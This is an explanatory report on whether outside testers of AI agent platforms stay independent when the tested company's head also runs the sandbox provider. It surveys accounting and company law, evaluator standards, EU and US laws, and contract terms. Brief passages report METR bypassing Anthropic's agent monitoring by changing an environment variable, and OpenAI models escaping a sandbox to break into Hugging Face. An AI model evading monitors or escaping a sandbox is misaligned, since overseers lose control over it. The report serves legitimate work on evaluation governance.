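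A smaller stake usually does not make the companies related. In the Foundation's examples, two companies are not related just because one person has significant influence over both, meaning a say in their policies without control. If R ran both P and S but held only 30% of each, they would normally remain unrelated, even though R would have no less power over the sandbox than in the 60% case.

Two other provisions could still make P and S related parties. A company that supplies another with key management services is a related party of the company that receives them, so if S employed R and lent R to P under a management contract, P would have to treat S as related. Accountants must also consider the substance of a relationship, not merely its legal form, and might find that R controls a company through an arrangement other than shares.

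The exclusion makes more sense given the purpose of IAS 24, which is to alert readers of accounts that related parties may have affected a company's profit or financial position, for example through sales at unusual prices. S could charge P a normal price and still discard every failed batch. A finding that P and S are unrelated under IAS 24 is therefore no evidence that S is a neutral host, and T should not cite it as such.

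### Company law on acting for both sides

Company law applies when R signs the hosting contract for both companies. Under Article 108 of Japan's Civil Code, a person who represents both sides of a deal has no authority to make it, unless both sides agreed beforehand or the act merely carries out an existing obligation. Under Article 356 of the Companies Act, directors who deal with their own company, for themselves or for somebody else, must disclose the important facts and get approval from the shareholders' meeting. In a company with a board, the board decides instead, and directors with a special interest in the deal cannot vote. Once the company has approved, Article 108 no longer bars the deal. For each company, R is a director acting for the other side, so both P and S need to approve.

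Article 398 of South Korea's Commercial Act similarly requires the director to disclose the important facts to the board in advance and get approval from at least two-thirds of all the directors. The terms and procedure must also be fair.

These rules protect the companies and, through them, their shareholders. They guard against R letting S overcharge P or selling S's services to P too cheaply. P's directors would ask whether the price is fair and who pays if something breaks. The report's readers have no vote, and the directors have little reason to object if the contract denies T its own copy of the logs. P's shareholders may even benefit from a flattering report.

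However, if P has no board and R owns all its shares, R is the only member of the shareholders' meeting that approves the contract. This is reasonable as company law because nobody else's investment is at stake, but it does not protect a customer who relies on the test.

Approval also covers only the deal between S and P. When S later shortens a time limit or declares a batch invalid, it is running its own business and makes no new contract with P, so no one has to tell either board. T can still make use of the procedure by asking for the board minutes to see what R disclosed and who approved the deal.

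The table applies each rule to the example.

| Rule | Result for P, S, T and R | Written for test environments? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 2-01 | T passes because R holds no post there. S would fail if it were P's auditor. | No. It binds financial auditors. |
| Accountants' code | R's position creates all five threats. T is open to pressure from R through both P and S. | No. It binds accountants. |
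| ISO/IEC 17020 | S could be a Type A inspector of P's platform only if R could not influence the outcome. T's own Type A status is doubtful if R can influence the result through S. | No, but it covers outside suppliers and the integrity of records. |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | T must assess R's position as a possible risk and make sure that S's sandbox meets the standard. | Partly. It covers outside facilities and equipment, but not AI sandboxes specifically. |
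| IAS 24 | P and S are not related parties just because R heads both. They are if R controls either one. | No. It covers financial statements. |
| Japanese and Korean company law | R needs approval from both P and S for the hosting contract. T has no say in it. | No. It protects companies and their shareholders. |

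## Do AI testing standards and laws cover the sandbox provider?

Most rules written for AI testing concern two parties, the developer and the evaluator, and take the test environment for granted, so they may fit the example no better than rules for accountants and inspectors do. Whether they cover R depends mainly on who counts as an evaluator and which ties count against independence.

Several of the strictest rules also have a narrow scope. They apply only to frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) or to uses of AI that the law classes as high-risk. P sells an agent that handles email and files, so it may well fall into neither category.

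### AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The forum's founding members include METR, RAND and Transluce. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the EU, has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

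AEF-1 requires openness about methods and four other conditions, which Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise:

- technical access, which means open-ended queries at a minimum and ideally the model's internals
- enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- analytic autonomy, so that the evaluator decides on the scope, the methods and how to present the results

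These conditions describe what an evaluator must have, no matter who supplies it. In the example, S supplies the computing power and time, and the sandbox's settings can restrict T's access. If S stopped every run after an hour, T could object that the test did not meet AEF-1, whatever S's reason. The standard therefore constrains some of what S does, even though S is not an evaluator.

It helps T less with evidence, because none of the listed conditions concerns who keeps the logs. T could argue that deciding which runs count is part of analytic autonomy, but that autonomy doesn't let T confirm whether the crash that S reports really happened.

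AEF-1 also has a conflict-of-interest rule that people who directly hold shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, should not take part in evaluating it. The rule doesn't cover R, because R isn't on T's team and, if R is a hired manager, may own no shares in P. One could argue that R takes part in the evaluation by deciding whether a failed batch counts. Shares in P would then disqualify R, but under the rule's wording, serving as corporate representative would not. This is odd, since the head of a company usually has more at stake in a clean report than someone with a few of its shares.

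Few tests are documented well enough to show that they meet all of AEF-1. Adan and colleagues checked eight evaluations involving African evaluators against the standard, and none documented all of its minimum conditions for those evaluators. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. A reader could therefore learn little about R from a gap in T's paperwork.

Some evaluators have adopted their own rules. In every assessment, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows principles that expand on AEF-1. METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. If T adopted METR's policy, it could disclose R's position under it. But T might reasonably read "conflicts" to mean only its own, and it has none.

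### A definition that includes the infrastructure

Adan and colleagues define independence more broadly than AEF-1's rule on shares does. They require that evaluators can use their judgment and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from "the organisations that provide the infrastructure". S provides infrastructure, so this definition covers it.

They distinguish two kinds of authority over a test. Design authority covers what to test, how to score it and how to write up the findings. Infrastructure authority covers computing power, data, funding and access to the model. An evaluator has infrastructure authority if it controls these resources for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw them at its own discretion. In the example, T has most of the design authority and S has much of the infrastructure authority.

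Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams with design authority alone had at most partial independence. Only two teams achieved a high rating, and both also controlled their infrastructure. The finding is weakened by the fact that the researchers' definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. They acknowledge this and describe the result as a documented pattern in a small number of cases.

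Under their framework, T's independence would be partial at best, whether or not S were related to P. Only the words "undue influence" in the definition can distinguish R's company from an ordinary host. An unrelated host could influence T to save itself money or trouble. Through R, the developer and the infrastructure provider could influence T for a shared purpose, which seems clearly what the definition is meant to exclude. However, the definition comes from a research paper, and nobody has to follow it.

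### Proposals for auditors and verification organisations

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter independence rules for audits of frontier developers. Besides financial disclosure and cooling-off periods, they want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

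A cooling-off period is meant for someone who leaves one job for another, but R holds both jobs at once. The proposal places these restrictions on auditors, so they would apply to S only if S counts as part of the audit. If they did apply, it would be strange to make P's former head wait before joining S while allowing P's current head to run it.

Another part of Brundage and colleagues' proposal deals with S better. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower levels, and can rule out any significant deception by the company at the highest. The proposal treats the first level as the best of current practice, and the top two are not yet technically and organisationally feasible.

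The levels depend on where the evidence comes from, so T could apply them without deciding whether S is an auditor. If R has authority over S's logs, T should treat those logs much like information from P. A test that relied on them would belong at a low level even if T's own staff were independent. T could reach a higher level only by checking the logs against evidence outside R's authority.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) focuses on who hires the tester. An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets specific requirements. Kalkar and colleagues want such bodies to examine ordinary products as well as frontier models. One of their examples is a tutoring program built on someone else's model, which makes the proposal more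 relevant to P than most.

Under the proposal, companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the verifier and pay it for reaching agreed milestones. A company could object that the verifier had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose a more lenient one. The verifier would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Kalkar and colleagues cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning, because banks paid for their own ratings and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating.

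In the example, T would no longer depend on R for its next commission. But the proposal might not change who hosts the test. Before testing, the verifier would write a plan stating what evidence it needed and where, how and for how long it would get access. An oversight body would check the plan and could reject an environment controlled by the tested company's representative, but only if it knew about R.

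Kalkar and colleagues directly mention companies like S once, saying that infrastructure vendors may give technical advice when the administrator invites bids but should not vote on who gets the work or "adjudicate their own work". This restriction concerns the award of contracts. If it also applied during a test, S could report a fault in its sandbox but could not decide alone that the fault made a batch invalid.

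Their rule on missing evidence would help T whatever S's status. Under it, a report should separate what passed, what failed and what the verifier could not assess, and a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result. The rule is meant to stop companies from passing a test by withholding information. Suppose S declares four batches invalid, gives T no usable records of them and then delivers a clean fifth batch. T would report four batches that it could not assess alongside the clean one, and readers would see that most of the runs were unexplained.

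Kalkar and colleagues also describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on developers from FAST Enterprises for data about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general requested data, the agency failed to provide complete and credible data on time, which impeded later audits. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the law should require developers to share information with those who verify deployed systems. A sandbox provider is in a similar position to the outside developer, but the duty would cover it only if extended to companies that merely host a test.

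Most of the institutions in this plan don't exist yet. T could still write parts of it into an ordinary contract, especially the right to report insufficient evidence.

### EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the wording that comes closest to describing R, but that wording applies to few systems. The Act provides for notified bodies, organisations that member states authorise to assess high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, the system's provider does the assessment itself. Notified bodies matter mainly for biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. An agent that handles customers' email and files would not normally need a notified body's assessment.

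Suppose instead that P sold a biometric system and T were the notified body. Under Article 31, T would have to be independent of P and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. T's top managers and assessment staff could not help to design, develop, market or use high-risk systems, or represent parties that do. R represents P, so R could not head T, even if R owned no shares in P.

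Under Article 33, a subcontractor that a notified body hires for "specific tasks connected with the conformity assessment" must also meet the requirements of Article 31. Running the test environment and recording the results seem to be such tasks, so if T hired S to do them, R's office at P would appear to disqualify S.

But in the example, P hires S, so S is P's supplier, not T's subcontractor, and Article 33 does not apply. The Act's assessment procedure still requires a notified body to carry out adequate tests itself if it isn't satisfied with the provider's own tests. T could treat tests in S's sandbox as P's tests and repeat the important ones elsewhere.

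The Act also provides for "AI regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised programmes that national authorities set up for companies developing new systems. The provisions on these programmes do not regulate a private company that rents out a test environment.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, which in practice means those of frontier developers. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent external evaluators unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched and cannot find a suitable evaluator. Evaluators should receive appropriate access, but the code does not specify what that means in practice. The AI Office's endorsement of parts of AEF-1 may help to settle this.

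The safety chapter would not apply to P unless P itself provided such a model. If it did, the code would require T to be independent, and R's position would matter to the extent that "independent" covers the environment as well as the evaluator.

### US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far they involved third-party evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks. The law does not require them to hire an evaluator, and a company could describe an evaluator's involvement accurately without mentioning who hosted the tests.

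Several states passed laws on outside verifiers in 2026. The table uses Kalkar and colleagues' summary of them.

| Law | What it does | Would it apply to P's agent platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, covering catastrophic risks | No, unless P is also a large frontier developer |
| California SB 813 | Lets organisations apply for state designation as verifiers | Only if P chooses a designated verifier |
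| California AB 1405 | Sets up a register that AI auditors must join by 2029 | Possibly through T, if T counts as an AI auditor |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Starts a pilot in which up to five approved verifiers assess AI systems | Only if P volunteers |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of whether verifiers would be useful | No |

The Illinois law is the strictest, but its wording does not fit R's role well. It requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies. T could meet that condition however closely R's two companies worked together, because the condition applies to T. If S were the auditor, its income from hosting P's tests might count against it. But R's power to represent P is not a financial tie, so a regulator would have to read "financially independent" broadly to include it.

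SB 813 is worded more broadly. Applicants for designation must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". The bill doesn't limit "independence" to financial independence here, and an applicant that documents its methods would normally have to explain where it runs its tests. California's Government Operations Agency, which decides on applications, could therefore ask T about its sandbox providers and who heads them. But designation covers an organisation in general, so the agency might approve T years before T first works with S on the test that R's position affects.

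The Connecticut pilot is the most practical route for a company like P, because it covers AI systems and not only frontier models. A verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If P's agent later leaked a customer's files, P might use the verification in its defence, and the customer would have good reason to ask who controlled the sandbox. The state's risk standards and the conditions for approval would determine whether the verifier had to ask that question earlier.

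Two federal proposals, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER AI Act, would require checks on frontier models or their developers every six months. Neither would apply to an ordinary agent platform.

### Japan, Singapore and other countries

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide is for AI developers and suppliers generally, so it covers P. Under the guide, companies would do most of their own evaluation, so R's authority over a test would not be unusual. Its advice to add experts with no direct part in the system could be a reason to keep R out of decisions about the results. But that advice applies to the evaluators, so P could follow it by commissioning T and still have S provide the environment.

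Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* gives the set-up of the test environment the same weight as the tests. It recommends that the environment resemble the one in which the system will run, and that evaluators access the system the way its users do.

Singapore AISI's recommendation helps T because it makes the environment part of the evaluator's job. T could not follow it if S built the mock websites and mailboxes without letting T inspect or change them. The recommendation would apply equally if S were unrelated to P, so it addresses T's loss of control over the environment but does not identify R as a conflict of interest.

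Elsewhere, self-assessment is the usual approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 136 provisions and finds self-assessment in 90 of them. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some provisions allow either. Where a company may legally assess its own system, a test hosted by another company with the same representative would hardly raise a legal question.

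The stronger requirements for outside review tend to come from financial supervision and data protection. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the central bank's 2026 guidance requires licensed financial institutions to have qualified external parties review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. If P sold its agent to a bank there, P could face an outside review even though it is not a frontier developer. T could meet the requirement that the reviewer be external and qualified, but that requirement alone would not make anyone examine R's role at S.

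### How the hosting contract affects the answer

No rule in force clearly covers R's double role in the example. The AI Act would come closest if the system needed a notified body and T hired S, because Article 31 bars those who represent the parties behind high-risk systems and Article 33 extends that bar to subcontractors. Under SB 813, an agency could consider R's position but doesn't clearly have to. Neither AEF-1's rule on shares nor the Illinois requirement of financial independence would cover a salaried manager who represents both P and S.

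Whether standards and laws cover S can therefore depend on who signs the hosting contract, even though the engineers, the servers and the person in charge stay the same. If T hires S, rules for subcontractors may apply, and T has an obvious reason to check S's management. If P hires S, the tested company is supplying the sandbox, and a rule about evaluators may not cover it. Because R can sign for both P and S, R can arrange the second contract without T's involvement.

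Outside the EU's notified-body system, moving the contract to T would do much less. T could negotiate better terms, but R would still head the company that runs the environment. AEF-1's rule on shares would also still not apply to a manager who owns none.

To cover this case reliably, a rule would have to apply to anyone who operates the test environment or keeps its records, regardless of who hired them, and count shared management as a tie. Adan and colleagues' definition meets the first condition. Article 31 comes close to the second because it disqualifies people based on whom they represent as well as what they own. Until a standard meets both conditions, T can call its work an independent evaluation under most of these texts without mentioning R.

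## How do cooperation agreements affect a tester's independence?

Even if T hired S itself, T would still need an agreement with P, which owns the platform and pays for the test. T has no other tie to P, so this agreement is P's most direct way to influence T. A tester can meet every rule on shareholdings and employment and still give up its right to publish in such an agreement.

### Agreements to exchange methods

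Some cooperation agreements involve no testing. On 29 October 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic to exchange information and best practices on how companies can evaluate the capabilities, limitations and risks of AI models (Japan AISI, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました*, 2025). On 29 May 2026, it signed another with OpenAI to exchange views on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, and to explore further cooperation (Japan AISI, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました*, 2026).

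If the institute had agreed to a commissioned test, one would expect the announcements to mention a test of a particular model, a fee or a report. Neither does, so the memoranda are not evidence that any Anthropic or OpenAI model is safe.

If P signed a similar memorandum with T, P could truthfully advertise that it "cooperates with T on AI safety" before T had tested anything. The exchange could also make a later test less informative, because P's engineers would already know how T scores agents.

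### The case for and against close cooperation

Testers accept restrictive terms because they can learn little without access. An outsider with an ordinary account can see what an agent does, but not the permissions and monitoring behind it.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators should have much deeper access. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators can use a developer's internal systems, talk to its staff and read its documents much as an employee could, usually in its offices. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read, caused an agent's traffic to be mislabeled, so that it could bypass the monitoring. METR said this flaw would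 be "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

An embedded evaluator depends on the tested company for almost everything, including the environment, so T's reliance on S's sandbox is not unusual. But embedded evaluators can check the logs against internal documents and what staff tell them, and readers know that the evaluators are using the tested company's systems. T might have only S's logs, and readers might assume that S is a neutral host.

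The main argument against close cooperation is that a company can withdraw access from a critical tester, which gives testers a reason to soften their criticism. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful author might have dropped those claims anyway, so it is hard to tell how much readers lost.

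There is also a selection effect. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be readier to commission one-off assessments when they expect favourable findings.

But criticism does not always end access. In May 2026, METR concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). By August, METR staff were working inside Anthropic with more access than before. This is a single case, though, and Anthropic is a prominent company under public scrutiny. P could hire another tester, and few people would notice.

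Testers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their work. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had apparently asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. Better contract terms would hardly have helped the institute.

### Nine terms in the agreement

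The table contrasts two invented wordings for each of nine terms in T's agreement with P.

| Term | Wording that preserves independence | Wording that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | T chooses the scenarios and may follow up unexpected findings. | T runs the scenarios listed in the annex. |
| Access | T gets the same access as P's own safety staff, and P explains any refusal in writing. | P provides the access that it considers reasonable. |
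| Confidentiality | T protects listed trade secrets and personal data. | T keeps everything it learns secret, including this agreement. |
| Fee | P pays a fixed fee on delivery, whatever the result. | P pays once it accepts the report. |
| Free compute or credits | P supplies what this test requires, and T returns the rest. | P gives T credits for general use and may renew them each year. |
| Review before publication | P has ten working days to point out errors, and T decides what to change. | T publishes only with P's written approval. |
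| Redaction | P may remove security details and trade secrets. T marks each gap and states whether it affects the findings. | P may remove any non-public information, and T may not mention that it did. |
| Termination | Either side may withdraw. T keeps its evidence and may publish what it has found. | P may end the test at any time, and T must then delete its records. |
| Legal protection | P will not sue T for good-faith testing and reporting within the agreed scope. | T compensates P for any loss that the report causes. |

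The scope of a cooperation agreement includes time as well as subject matter. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI agreed to further visits, and the work took six days. The investigators used the extra time to clarify questions and address limitations in earlier drafts. A contract that fixed the original dates would have given OpenAI a simple reason to refuse the extra visits.

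**Access** needs a precise definition, because a broad promise may not deliver much of it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching evaluators' access to that of particular employees, such as those who do similar risk assessments. If P refused a request, T could then point to what P's own staff can see.

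**Confidentiality** is often reasonable, since a tester may see trade secrets or unfixed security flaws. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename. As a result, fewer colleagues can check their work. Secrecy does more harm when it hides the relationship itself, as it did for a time with OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. T should at least remain free to state who commissioned, paid for and hosted the test.

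### Fees and free credits

Payment on acceptance is common in software contracts, but in a safety test it lets P withhold the fee until P likes the report. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to refuse payments that depend on the outcome and to avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess. T can refuse a success bonus, but as a commercial firm it can't avoid a commercial tie with the company that pays it.

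METR avoids the problem by relying mainly on donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge customers for. Gyges (2026) objects in the essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR is not independent when it accepts millions of dollars' worth of them.

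The objection to free tokens is stronger for some uses than for others. When a tester uses them to test the donor's own model, they are a form of access, and the result would be no more reliable if the tester had paid for them. But a tester that uses them for other research saves money, and it would lose that saving if the company stopped supplying tokens after a critical report. METR uses free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the objection applies to it to some extent.

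### Review, redaction and withdrawal

Letting a company check a draft for errors usually improves the report, but giving it a veto is more dangerous, even if the company never uses it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three METR reviewers did not change their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review but is little evidence about the effect of vetoes, because readers never see a review that a company blocks. METR expected different terms in future. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analyses under the arrangement it announced in October.

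Redaction does less damage if the tester can comment on it. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions, each explained in a footnote. It judged that one passage labelled as intellectual property was just commercially sensitive. It also thought that publishing the five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. Readers could therefore see where the gaps were and had a second opinion on whether they mattered.

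The permitted grounds for redaction also matter. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed four: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and the confidences of third parties. Under this proposal, a developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Commercial sensitivity is the hardest ground to limit. A finding that P's agent leaks files would be highly commercially sensitive, so P could redact it on that ground. T would do better to agree with P on a list of trade secrets that may be redacted.

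A right to withdraw can have the same effect as a veto. In METR's four-company pilot, any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't rule out that a fifth company started and left. Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer can block the findings, but the purpose and dates of the assessment still become public. They warn that publishing only these details could create a false sense of security. P might advertise that T had examined its platform for two weeks and not mention that P had blocked the report.

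Legal terms can influence a tester before anyone goes to court. If T were a small firm and had to compensate P for lost sales, it might soften its report to avoid that risk. Charnock and colleagues recommend considering a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The agreement should also preserve whistleblowing rights and set out what happens if a court orders the tester to hand over its records. A US federal court once ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and fear of similar orders can make companies reluctant to share documents.

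### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed recent example is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

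METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

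Outsiders can read METR's estimate that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they can't check much of the reasoning behind it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

The terms did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The arrangement seems to have protected METR's judgment much better than the public's ability to check it.

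Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing personally, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. The essay also warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Huo and Inskeep (2026), in *AI assessors says current science hasn't caught up to the safety measures*, report similar caution from other evaluators. T has the easier task of counting unauthorised actions in 50 runs, but if P redacted the transcripts, readers would have to take T's count on trust too.

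### Personal ties and long engagements

Embedded evaluators may become friendly with the people whose work they assess, or hope to work for the company later. Charnock and colleagues discuss three safeguards and their drawbacks.

Rotating evaluators between assessments makes them less likely to become too sympathetic to a company. But each new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and a small organisation may not have enough people to rotate. Colleagues who are not based at the company can review the findings instead.

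Evaluators may be tempted to soften their findings in the hope of a job at the company they assessed or one of its competitors. A cooling-off period before they can take such a job reduces this temptation. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. However, such restrictions may make fewer experts want to become evaluators.

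Disclosing conflicts is easier and excludes nobody, but the conflicts remain. Charnock and colleagues still consider disclosing and managing conflicts particularly important, because excluding everyone with past connections to AI companies would leave too few qualified people.

Gyges doubts that METR could be a meaningful check on Anthropic even with good disclosure. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 staff, while Anthropic employs thousands. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

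Some of these problems have practical remedies. METR could hire more people or keep staff with close friends at Anthropic off the assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges's point about access is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. A contract can make withdrawal more visible or more expensive, but it does not give the evaluator a regulator's powers.

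### T's agreement with P, and what changes if S signs

If T gets the better wording for all nine terms, P can no longer block the report, tie the fee to the result or end the test quietly. That would remove most of P's direct influence over T.

Cooperation agreements with P would help T much less with the sandbox, because S has promised T nothing. If S fails to deliver complete logs, T can complain only to P, and P can reply that S is a separate company. R could decide to withhold the logs as head of S, then approve that reply as head of P. P's hosting contract with S might require S to cooperate with T, but R represents both companies and could agree to change it.

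T could ask P to guarantee S's performance, so that any failure by S counts as a breach by P. A company would hesitate to guarantee an unrelated provider's performance, but P has less reason to refuse because its own representative, R, can instruct S's staff. If P refused, T would also learn something about how R intends to use that authority.

If the sandbox provider also signs the agreement, it can owe duties directly to the tester. For example, the provider could promise to give the tester a copy of the logs as each run proceeds, to report every run that starts, and not to change the settings or restart a batch without the tester's consent. The tester would then have a claim against the provider if records went missing. Lawsuits are slow, though, so the tester should also have the right to disclose publicly that the provider broke a promise.

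Having S sign the agreement could also make T's position worse. S might ask for its own right to review the report and redact details of the sandbox's security. R could then object to a passage either as a product secret of P or as a security detail of S. S might also want the right to stop the test for technical reasons. R could then end the test through S, even after giving up P's right to do so. To avoid this, the agreement could give S duties but no say over the report, and treat a withdrawal by S as a withdrawal by P.

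An ordinary confidentiality clause, in which the sandbox provider promises not to pass the tester's scenarios to the platform, would not be enough when one person heads both companies. The clause would have to bar that person from seeing the scenarios before the runs and name another manager at the sandbox provider to handle them.

Benefits from S need the same scrutiny as benefits from P. If S offered T free sandbox time for tests of other companies' products, T would depend on R's goodwill for more than this one fee. The agreement should therefore limit free hosting to the test of P's platform.

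If S were a party, the agreement would have three parties but only two negotiators, because R would represent both P and S. T would gain enforceable promises about the evidence, but R would still manage the staff who have to keep those promises.

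## Do ties to the tested company change results?

Contract terms and independence rules are worth the effort only if ties like R's tend to change results. A real case would be the best evidence, but searches of company notices and news in Japanese, Korean, Chinese and English found no published test in which one person represented both the tested platform's company and the sandbox provider.

One may still have gone unreported, because most makers of AI agents publish little about who tests them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them and no published internal safety results for 25. A company in P's position could use a related sandbox without outsiders learning of it.

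Two papers come fairly close. *APort Vault* (2026) tests a payment-authorisation product made by its author's company, and the author designed, ran and analysed the test. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) assesses a platform, and its first author heads a company that helped to develop that platform and holds shares in the platform's operator. Both papers disclose these ties, so readers know that the assessments are first-party, whereas T is an outsider.

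The remaining evidence comes from AI companies with other ties to their evaluators and from fields where researchers have measured the effects of such ties. In the AI cases, it is easy to show that a tie existed but much harder to show that it changed a result.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers from the internet. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

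On the same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when Epoch AI explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the relationship until around the launch of o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the relationship. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and most of the solutions. Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

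OpenAI also ran the December test itself, so it was the platform company, the tester and the owner of the questions. The public, however, knew the benchmark as the work of an independent research group.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public release of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. The drop from 25% in OpenAI's December test has several innocent explanations. OpenAI had probably let the model use more computing power, the two tests used different versions of the problem set, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested. None of this shows whether OpenAI trained on the answers.

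The 50 held-out problems offer a better check. If a company had trained on the solutions it owned, its model should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. But the check can detect only a large effect. Suppose that a model solves 20% of both groups, that the groups are equally difficult, and that there are 250 problems in the larger one. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

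√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.062, or about 6 percentage points.

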